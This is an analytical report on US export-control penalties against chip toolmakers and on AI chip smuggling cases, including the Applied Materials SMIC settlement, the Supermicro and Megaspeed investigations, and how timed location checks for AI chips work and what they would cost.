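Applied Materials' ion implanters are chipmaking machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company built the core of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sent them directly to customers. SMIC, one of its most important customers, bought 180 Applied Materials tools of various kinds for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. Most of those tools did not need a licence at the time.

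In spring 2020 the company's trade-compliance group began preparing for possible restrictions on SMIC and other customers with military links. It developed a "dual-build" process, in which workers in Gloucester would partly build an implanter and a South Korean subsidiary would finish it and ship it to China. The last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC left Gloucester on 21 September 2020.

Four days later BIS sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for implanters and certain other goods going to SMIC, because of an unacceptable risk of military use. The compliance group told senior executives the same day. The next day a managing director in the implanter business told employees to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything covered by the EAR.

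Applied Materials applied for licences to supply SMIC from Gloucester, but it worried that BIS would take too long or refuse, and it expanded its Korean operation without waiting for an answer. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* quotes a managing director's warning in January 2021 that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". The company stood to lose between $112 million and $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. Its leaders promised SMIC they would push the Korean shipments as soon as possible.

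The first machine left South Korea in March 2021. By June 2022 the company had made 54 unlicensed reexports to SMIC and its subsidiaries. BIS also charged it with two attempts, in November 2020 and July 2022, bringing the total to 56 violations involving about $126 million of equipment.

The work in South Korea consisted of assembly and testing. Nearly all the remaining parts came from Gloucester with the half-built machines. One type of module was stored in South Korea and then shipped to China unchanged. Applied Materials expanded its Korean plant to create a process used only for SMIC, and continued to supply implanters to every other customer from Gloucester.

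#### Why BIS rejected the company's argument

Applied Materials thought that the Korean work took the machines outside US export law. It borrowed a test from customs law called "substantial transformation", under which a product's origin changes if work done abroad turns it into something fundamentally different. If the implanters had become Korean products, the EAR would generally have covered them only if they contained more than 25% controlled American content, and the company believed they were below that limit.

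The company built this theory into its compliance system. Software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff could override the block if a machine passed a checklist. The company's analysis relied heavily on the hours people had worked on the machine in South Korea.

BIS replied that the EAR contain no such test. Workers had started each machine in the United States to fill an order from SMIC, and almost everything needed to finish it in South Korea also came from the United States. The work in South Korea therefore created no new Korean product, and the 25% limit was irrelevant. Each machine remained a US product, and sending it to SMIC required a licence.

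The company's theory had some basis. The EAR define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made", and many companies used the customs test instead, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Collmann Griffin, a former BIS official, told the research firm Kharon that the analysis made sense in other contexts. BIS still has not explained how much foreign work would change a machine's origin.

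But Applied Materials' shipments were a poor case for testing an unwritten rule. A module that sat in storage had hardly been transformed, and the company created the Korean process to keep supplying a customer BIS had specifically warned it about. It was already applying to BIS for licences to sell to SMIC and could easily have asked whether the Korean machines needed them too, but BIS's order does not mention any such question.

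Arnold & Porter interprets the evidence as active evasion. BIS's order says Applied Materials developed the process "with a misunderstanding" of the law, and the company used the same word when it announced the settlement (Applied Materials, 2026). These accounts are compatible, because a company can design a route to avoid a restriction and still believe the route is legal.

#### The settlement

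Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the equipment. BIS (2026) described this as the maximum allowed by law and its second-highest penalty ever. Dibble and McBride (2026) write in *Export Enforcement Update* that mitigating factors bring most settlements below the maximum, often far below. In its order, BIS recorded no credit for disclosure or cooperation. It acknowledged that Applied Materials had a compliance programme and had applied for more than 1,100 licences, but neither seems to have reduced the penalty.

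Applied Materials must also conduct internal audits of its sales of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027, with each report due the following July. For three years, BIS can activate a denial order if the company misses a payment or an audit. Dibble and McBride call such an order "effectively the death penalty" for a firm so dependent on exports. About 90% of the company's revenue came from overseas during the period of the violations. BIS said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked there.

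Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission also sent subpoenas to Applied Materials in February 2024, and the Commerce Department sent another that May, according to Silicon UK's *US Extends Probe Into Applied Materials Over Alleged China Shipments*. The company says that the Justice Department and the Commission have closed their investigations without action. It gave no reasons, but a sincere mistake about the law could have made wilfulness difficult to prove, even though it was no defence to the civil charges.

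In April 2026, two months after the settlement, the Commerce Department sent new letters to the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. FDD (2026) reports that the letters concerned Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. A toolmaker that responded by finishing its machines in another country would now find it very hard to claim to have misunderstood the rules.

### Why GlobalFoundries paid so little

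In a smaller settlement, Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, agreed in January 2026 to pay $1.5 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure sensors and similar items to a SMIC factory in Beijing. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values the items at about $2.85 million. Exyte, which disclosed the deliveries itself, knew that SMIC would receive the goods but had not realised that a delivery from one Chinese company to another could need an American licence.

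BIS charged Exyte with causing or aiding a violation, a broadly worded charge, even though Exyte had not known that a licence was needed. But unlike a chipmaker with a dishonest customer, Exyte had intended the goods to reach the barred buyer.

| Firm and settlement date | Goods and buyer | What the firm knew | Voluntary disclosure | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
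| Seagate, April 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | The buyer | None mentioned | $1.105 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Wafers to SJ Semiconductor | That shipments there needed a licence, but an error prevented screening | Yes | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Design tools to a military university | Chinese staff knew the buyer and hid it | Not to prosecutors | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% |
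| Exyte, January 2026 | Factory components to SMIC | The buyer, but not the licence requirement | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Ion implanters to SMIC | The buyer, but it misread the law | None mentioned | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |

Cadence's figure exceeds 200% because the $45.3 million covers only 56 of its 61 violations. If the criminal case is included, Cadence paid about 310%. The table covers only the main cases. It omits, for example, Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, which Fenwick also mentions, and the $180,000 penalty BIS imposed on Indium Corporation over 11 exports.

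Applied Materials paid two dollars in penalties for each dollar of goods it shipped unlawfully, compared with about three cents for GlobalFoundries. At GlobalFoundries' rate, Applied Materials would have owed $3.7 million.

Disclosure explains part of the difference. Under BIS's current guidelines, the maximum starting penalty is four times as high for an egregious violation that BIS uncovers as for an ordinary one that the firm discloses. But as a share of the goods' value, Applied Materials' penalty was 68 times as high as GlobalFoundries'. Most of the gap must therefore come from BIS's judgment about how each company behaved.

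GlobalFoundries understood the law but failed to notice that it was shipping to a listed company. Applied Materials knew the buyer, had received a personal warning about it, and created a new production process to keep supplying it. BIS evidently considered Applied Materials' bad legal theory, which executives had adopted to keep a valuable customer, much worse than GlobalFoundries' database error.

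Cooperation also mattered. BIS praised GlobalFoundries for cooperating but gave no sign that Applied Materials had earned similar credit. Applied Materials may still have cooperated, since companies often hand over documents under subpoena without earning much credit. The harm probably differed too, because SJ Semiconductor was processing wafers for someone else's customer, while SMIC could use an ion implanter to make chips for years.

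Exyte's case shows that the reward for disclosure is hard to predict. Exyte and GlobalFoundries both came forward, and neither seems to have deliberately broken the law, yet Exyte paid 18 times as much relative to the value of its goods. Exyte knew that SMIC was the buyer, and BIS criticised its compliance programme as inadequate. The change of administration between the two settlements may also have mattered. The official in charge of enforcement in 2024 urged companies to disclose and cooperate, while in its 2025 and 2026 announcements BIS emphasised strong penalties as a deterrent.

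More such cases are likely. Morrison Foerster reports that Congress increased BIS's budget by 23% for the 2026 financial year and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor-related enforcement.

### What a location check would have told each firm

If these penalties are typical of what chip firms fear, a location check would do little to reduce their risk, because it shows where a product went and the seller already knew that in most of these cases.

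Applied Materials' shipments are the clearest example of violations that a location check would not have prevented. The shipping documents named SMIC as the customer and China as the destination, and the machines went to SMIC's factories for installation. A working location check would have confirmed that every machine was where the company meant to send it. To avoid the violations, the company needed to interpret the law correctly or get an answer from BIS before the first shipment.

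Seagate had announced that it would keep selling to Huawei, so a check on its hard drives could only have confirmed the sales. Exyte knew that its components were going into a SMIC factory, and an alert placing them in Beijing would not have shown the company that American law applied to a delivery within China.

GlobalFoundries is a slightly harder case, because its staff had overlooked the significance of the recipient. But the company had itself sent the wafers to SJ Semiconductor, and its shipping records already contained the information it needed. Location checks also do not work on wafers, because the chips have no power or network connection until they are cut out, packaged and installed. Entering the recipient correctly in the screening system would have prevented the violations at almost no cost.

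Cadence is a partial exception. Its sales staff in China knew that the equipment was on the university's campus, but its compliance staff in the United States apparently did not. Hardware, including machines on loan, made up about 70% of the value of the goods and could in principle have reported its location. Sending those reports directly to the American compliance team might have exposed the deception years before 2020, but if they had gone to the Shanghai sales office, the people hiding the customer's identity could have hidden them too.

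Even then, the check would have had to be precise. Cadence's records already placed CSCC in Changsha, where the university has its main campus, so a check accurate only to the nearest city would have matched those records and might even have reassured the compliance team. Locating the machine on the campus would have shown that the address was false, but the team could also have discovered this by looking up the address on a map.

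The Cadence case therefore supports location checks as a way for a head office to supervise its foreign staff. It is weaker evidence for a safe harbour, because a firm whose employees knowingly supplied a barred buyer should not qualify for one.

To avoid protecting conduct like that in these cases, a safe harbour would have to exclude a firm's own unlicensed exports and reexports, and cover only what a customer did with the goods after a lawful sale. Suppose Congress instead protected any firm from diversion penalties as long as its products carried working location checks and it reported any that turned up in an unexpected place. Applied Materials could have met both conditions while shipping 54 machines to SMIC, because the machines would all have been where the company expected them to be.

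## Whether firms pay when their customers divert the chips

As of 5 December 2026, US authorities do not appear to have penalised any chip designer, foundry or server maker because an independent customer diverted its AI chips. Prosecutors have instead charged the alleged smugglers and, in one case, a server maker's co-founder. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, reportedly faced a penalty of more than $1 billion over chips that ended up with Huawei, but BIS has not announced one.

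The government can punish a seller for what a distributor does with its goods, and has done so in another industry. The Treasury Department, which enforces separate sanctions on Iran, fined Epsilon Electronics, a California car-stereo seller, about $4.1 million because a distributor in Dubai was reselling its products in Iran. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld Epsilon's liability for most of the shipments. Treasury had to show only that Epsilon had reason to know the stereos were meant for Iran, not that they had arrived there. Epsilon later settled for $1.5 million.

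BIS has not publicly brought a similar case against a maker of AI chips or servers. It can close a case with a warning letter, so it may have dealt with some firms privately.

### How much smuggling there is to punish

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. These figures measure computing power, so a newer chip that can do the work of two H100s counts as two, and the number of physical chips could be quite different.

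Epoch's range is wide because smuggled sales are unreported, so estimates of the total rely on indirect evidence. The true figure could plausibly be less than half the median or more than double it. If the rest of China's stock stayed the same, smuggled chips would supply about 18% of the country's AI computing power at the bottom of the range and 55% at the top.

CSIS instead cites analysts who think more than 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022. That total may include lawful purchases, because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips to be legal to sell in China.

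At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the smuggled chips would be worth about $16.5 billion by Epoch's median estimate, and about $7 billion to $40 billion across its full range. The largest prosecution so far concerns servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 15% of the median. The comparison is rough because a server contains other expensive parts and newer chips provide more computing power for the money. But even at the bottom of Epoch's range, that case would cover less than half of the smuggling. With this many chips smuggled, it would be surprising if no seller had ever overlooked a red flag.

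### Whom prosecutors have charged

The Justice Department has mostly pursued people who allegedly bought chips under false pretences and sent them to China. Morrison Foerster describes three such cases from 2025, and a fourth, much larger case followed in March 2026.

| Case | Whom prosecutors charged | Alleged method | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals | A Californian company sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | About $1 million in payments from one company in China, plus other funds |
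| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Two US citizens and two Chinese nationals | A Florida front company used fake contracts for buyers in Malaysia and Thailand | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Several people, including the heads of two small technology companies | Straw purchasers had chips relabelled in US warehouses | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports |
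| Supermicro servers, March 2026 | The server maker's co-founder and two other men | Servers assembled in the United States went to China | $2.5 billion of servers |

None of these cases appears to include a charge against the company that made the chips or servers.

Some of the buyers should have looked odd to their suppliers. Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry, ordered advanced AI chips, much like the bakery in BIS's guidance that orders sophisticated lasers. ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips the company exported. A supplier that noticed these signs and sold anyway might have had knowledge in the legal sense. But the supplier was not necessarily the manufacturer, since a small front company may buy from a reseller.

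The smugglers also had good reason to deceive their suppliers. In another case from March 2026, prosecutors accused three men, Zheng, Kelly and English, of conspiring to smuggle chips and break export controls. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from the court records in which Zheng told Kelly to delete all references to China from a document. Kelly replied that they had already shared the details with other people. Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". A seller deceived by doctored paperwork has a good defence, because it had no warning to ignore, but that defence is much weaker if its sales team received an unedited version.

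By mid-November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The alleged smuggling involved semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Singapore has also charged several people since early 2025 over purchases of AI servers.

### The Supermicro case

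Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun of conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Liaw co-founded Supermicro and has denied the charges. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

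The Supermicro case comes closer to a manufacturer than any other AI-chip case, but it is not a simple example of diversion by a customer. If a senior insider knew that servers sold to a foreign buyer were really going to China, BIS could treat the sales as Supermicro's own unlicensed exports without having to prove that anyone else at the company knew. BIS could also argue that the insider's knowledge was the company's, as it did with Cadence's sales staff in China.

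Supermicro could respond that the men deceived it too. In what appears to be the same case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse to hide that the real ones were gone. If the dummies were meant to fool Supermicro's own compliance staff, the company would look more like a victim. But it would still have received the revenue, which makes it harder to argue that an insider acted purely against its interests. Deception would be a better defence to a criminal charge, which requires wilfulness, than to a civil charge of exporting without a licence.

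If BIS proved that all $2.5 billion of sales were unlawful, the maximum civil penalty would be $5 billion, about 20 times what Applied Materials paid. BIS has not announced any such case, and a criminal trial could take years, but the government may still be interested in Supermicro. Prosecutors who subpoenaed Nvidia in late 2026 reportedly asked about the diversion of Supermicro's products. Supermicro says it will continue to cooperate with law enforcement.

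Nvidia is one step further removed because it supplies chips to Supermicro, an American company, and a sale within the United States is not an export. To hold Nvidia liable for the servers, BIS would have to show that Nvidia knew what would happen to them or that it caused or aided the violation. A chip designer that sells through server makers is therefore much better protected from liability than the server makers are.

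### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when BIS's wider foreign-direct-product rules took effect. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, apparently for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

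In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. If that sum was the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales, the chips would have been worth about $500 million. TSMC said it obeyed the law and was cooperating with the department.

BIS could penalise TSMC for its own unlicensed shipment rather than for its customer's dishonesty. TSMC makes chips with American technology, so it may need a US licence to supply an advanced AI chip to any company headquartered in China. If Sophgo's design exceeded the performance limits, TSMC could be strictly liable for shipping it to Sophgo, even if the chip had never reached Huawei. Under its special rule for Huawei, BIS would also have to prove that TSMC knew a listed Huawei company was involved.

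A foundry can study a customer's design before it makes the chip, so TSMC had some chance to notice the problem, though Sophgo may have understated what the chip could do. BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025 to deal with this problem, but BIS would have to judge TSMC's earlier shipments by the law in force at the time of shipment.

BIS's investigation of TSMC seems to have produced no penalty by early December 2026. In February BIS described the $252.5 million Applied Materials settlement as its second-highest penalty ever. A $1 billion penalty on TSMC would have moved that settlement to third, so BIS had presumably not imposed one by then, and it does not appear to have announced one since. It may still be investigating or negotiating, or it may have dropped the matter without saying so publicly.

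### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, could become the first major test of a chip designer's liability for a foreign customer. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. Evertiq cites earlier reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over about two years. Some of the difference may be hardware that was contracted for but not delivered.

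The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025 over suspected false declarations connected with server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

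The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. Its joint statement with Commerce was meant to correct inaccurate information about the case (Department of Justice, 2026), but according to Evertiq it does not identify which reports were wrong. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed American chips, but the listing does not make earlier sales unlawful.

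Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously", has cooperated with US authorities and has hired an American law firm to conduct a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could help settle the matter, but only if the law firm can inspect the hardware and match it to Nvidia's sales records.

Even if Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips, that would not necessarily be diversion, because until recently they could often rent computing power from data centres abroad without breaking US export rules. Nvidia would have a strong defence if the chips stayed in Malaysia and Megaspeed rented them out lawfully. If Megaspeed moved the chips to China, Nvidia's liability would depend mainly on what it knew when it sold or serviced them.

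Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 helps its defence over anything that happened afterwards. It does not show what the company knew before Commerce asked for its records, when Megaspeed was already buying billions of dollars of chips. Investigators would want to know what Nvidia's staff had learned about Megaspeed's owners, its customers and the data centres where it planned to install the chips.

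Jensen Huang has admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, and this possible source of information has received a great deal of attention. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore police investigated her, though not for espionage, and concluded in February 2026 that there was too little evidence that she had committed an offence. They gave her a warning because they thought she had knowingly provided inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from re-entering the country.

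Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. Export liability depends more on what Nvidia learned from her and others about where the chips were going, and a chief executive's knowledge would probably count as the company's.

### The subpoenas and Nvidia's denials

Prosecutors subpoenaed Nvidia in late 2026 for information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers. Sources told reporters that the Justice Department was treating Nvidia as a witness. According to AsiaOne, Attorney General Todd Blanche told Fox News that Nvidia was cooperating and was "not a target of an investigation". Nvidia said it cooperates with all government requests for information.

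Prosecutors have reason to ask Nvidia for evidence even if they suspect only its customers, because its sales records could show who bought which chips and where the buyers said they would install them. ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) notes that the Justice Department often subpoenas companies as witnesses.

Being a witness does not give Nvidia immunity. Prosecutors can change their view of a company as they read its documents, and their view of a criminal case does not bind BIS in a civil one. Applied Materials, for example, paid the maximum civil penalty even though prosecutors took no action.

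In his prepared remarks for the House interview, Huang said that Nvidia had "complied with all applicable export control and national security laws" and had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them to China. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

The second denial is narrower than the legal test for knowledge, which also includes being aware that diversion is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. Huang's broader claim that Nvidia obeyed the law would cover both, but so far there is little public evidence to test it.

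Nvidia's earlier statements may make its denials harder to accept. In May 2025, Huang claimed that nobody was diverting AI chips, according to a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that Nvidia's customers understood that diversion was not allowed. Weight is a weak barrier to smugglers who can hire freight companies. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in the same month as Huang's remark, but the letter does not establish that he knew about the investigation at the time.

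Congress is also examining the government's part in these cases. The White House says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia and chip exports to China. Congress cannot fine Nvidia for an export violation, but its inquiries could reveal documents that BIS or prosecutors later use.

### Chips sold with the government's approval

The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Commerce had approved Nvidia's sale of at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to firms with ties to China's military (Appel 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). The figure is larger than Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, but the two should not be added together or treated as measures of the same problem, because Epoch estimated smuggled computing power and the committee counted chips that Nvidia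 sold with permission.

If Commerce authorised a sale to a particular Chinese company and the chips went there for the approved use, there was no diversion. The committee may have good reason to criticise Commerce for approving the sales, but a firm that follows a valid licence has not broken export law. Nvidia could be liable only if something else was wrong with the transactions, such as false information in a licence application or a breach of the licence's conditions.

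A location check would not have prevented these sales either, because Commerce had approved the Chinese buyers. The check could have confirmed that the chips had reached them. Lawmakers who object to those buyers would need to change the licensing policy rather than the penalties for diversion.

### Whether firms should expect BIS to act

How seriously a manufacturer takes diversion liability may depend on how hard BIS pursues these cases. On 3 December 2026, Boswell and Vincent reported for CBS News, in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, that people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm accused Lutnick and others of interference. Dozens of investigations allegedly stalled in 2025, and frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI.

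*'This stinks to high heavens'* (Edwards, 2026), a summary of the CBS report, quotes one source as saying there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies. The source alleged that officials cut the cases back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. Another official said that investigations of some high-volume exporters "just went away". Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

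*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a New York Times report, supports parts of this account. In August 2025, Teter emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler had instructed them to keep handling the case by the book, but some officials thought the contact was improper and could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

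Commerce stopped its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyer got in touch, but Kessler did not necessarily order it to stop. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect a criminal case from any complaint about the lawyer's contact. Bloomberg has reported that BIS staff later had to send all requests concerning Nvidia through Kessler. That rule could slow an investigation even if he never blocked one, though a bureau might also want one person to coordinate its dealings with such an important company.

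The allegations come mostly from unnamed sources, and the news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. Former officials may also resent the way they left. But the complaints are specific and have appeared in several outlets. Former officials had alleged in an earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. When it denied the allegations, the department did not explain what became of the 50 or 60 investigations, if there were that many.

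Some cases survived and led to prosecutions. The Supermicro case, which began at Commerce before the FBI joined, led to the largest of the smuggling indictments. The Justice Department is still pursuing Megaspeed. It has brought charges in six investigations, roughly a tenth of the number the CBS source gave, but the two counts may cover different cases, and investigators normally close many cases without charging anyone.

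Whether a manufacturer is penalised can depend on which agency takes the case. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, so they concentrate on people who forged documents or lied about destinations. BIS can bring a civil case against a company that ignored red flags without proving that it deliberately broke the law. If BIS hands a case to prosecutors and never returns to it, a careless seller may pay nothing even if the smuggler goes to prison.

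In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that the United States was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Congress has also given BIS a larger budget, but CSIS still considers the agency under-resourced and recommends more staff, better analysis of supply chains and more officers in the countries that smugglers use.

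BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year, so it can inspect only a small fraction of the data centres that buy AI chips. One officer covers both Singapore and Malaysia, which feature repeatedly in the smuggling cases. The checks can work. ALX Solutions failed one in Singapore, and prosecutors cited that failure in their complaint. But an empty building is evidence against the buyer, not the manufacturer. To penalise the manufacturer, BIS would also need people to read years of emails and sales records.

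Export cases are also slow, so firms that have escaped penalties so far could still face them. BIS settled with Seagate about a year and a half after its last unlawful sale, with Applied Materials after about three and a half years, and with Cadence nearly five years after it stopped selling to the military university. The government generally has five years from a violation to bring a civil penalty case. A chipmaker that overlooked a red flag in late 2024 could therefore still face a case in 2029, under a different administration and possibly a much less sympathetic head of BIS.

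## What location verification can and cannot prove

A location check can show that a particular chip was within a certain distance of a known place when it replied, but not who owned the chip, who was using it or whether the seller had the right licence.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

The method relies on a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores in each chip. The chip can sign a message with the key without revealing it, and a server with the matching public information can confirm which chip signed. The check has four steps:

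1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can cover at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. It will usually be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. The chip also takes time to sign its reply. If signing took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit would fall to 800 km, but subtracting that time is safe only if the exact signing time is known.

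If a chip replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,000 km of that server. This would rule out mainland China, which is nearly twice as far away, but would not show that the chip was in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 1,000 km. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) puts the precision of such methods at between about 10 km and 1,000 km, which is often enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

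A fast reply is much stronger evidence than a slow one. IAPS gives the example of a server in Osaka checking a chip bought by a Japanese company. If the chip is in Tokyo, a signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server and makes China implausible. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes about 24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km, an area that includes Shanghai but also all of Japan, so the slow reply does not rule China out or prove that the chip is there.

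Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and IAPS considers them too easy to fake.

### Prototypes and Fleet Intelligence

Developers have built a rudimentary version of the timed check for Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites such prototypes as proof that the technology is ready. The prototypes show that an existing chip can sign a reply while a server times it, but they are much weaker evidence that the check would work reliably in thousands of data centres or against a smuggler with physical access to the chip.

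Trade associations want developers to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. A gradual rollout would avoid the problem, and Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies could be that rollout if Nvidia published the results.

Researchers disagree about how long a full system would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated timed location tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think firms could introduce it in about one year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software versions feasible in the near term but says that hardware with strong protection against tampering still needs research.

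Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most important commercial test of location verification so far, but the company's December 2025 announcement presented it as a tool for monitoring power, temperature and errors in data centres. An Nvidia official said it would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025).

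Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. It was free and worked with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It could use a signed report to check a chip's identity and firmware on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. This is a significant gap because smugglers have had years to acquire Hopper chips.

The signed report shows that a genuine chip with unaltered firmware answered, but not where the chip was. In the version that Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* describes, customers assign their machines to "compute zones" and can edit each zone's GPS coordinates. A customer could therefore enter the coordinates of a data centre in Malaysia for machines located elsewhere. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes inventory lists, health alerts and integrity checks, but no timed location check.

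Those guides predate November 2026, when Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system now uses communication delays, along with other data from the servers, to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Nvidia may have added this after it wrote the guides, or may not have documented it there. A regulator would need to know whether the location in a Fleet Intelligence report comes from a measured distance or from an address typed in by the customer, because the two deserve very different weight.

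Customers also have to install the software on each machine. A server without it does not appear on the dashboard, so a report that every enrolled chip is in Malaysia does not show where the others are. To identify the unenrolled chips, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled ones with its sales records, and get records from server makers and distributors for chips it did not sell directly to customers.

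The strongest account of Nvidia's private view comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who once designed chips. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded to the Chip Security Act's technical demands with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not a neutral witness, because he sponsors the bill and had been saying since at least May 2025 that the technology was readily available. But Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

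Even if Foster remembers the conversation accurately, it proves less than it appears to. The bill would also accept audits and company attestations, which Nvidia could provide without any timed check. Being able to build a location check also doesn't mean a company can promise that smugglers will never defeat it.

### What the checks would cost

The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed several dozen servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 50 servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years.

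In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald estimated the cost of the servers alone at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which matches the figures Transformer reported. They cite the 2024 paper, although it assumed fewer servers and a lower cost for each.

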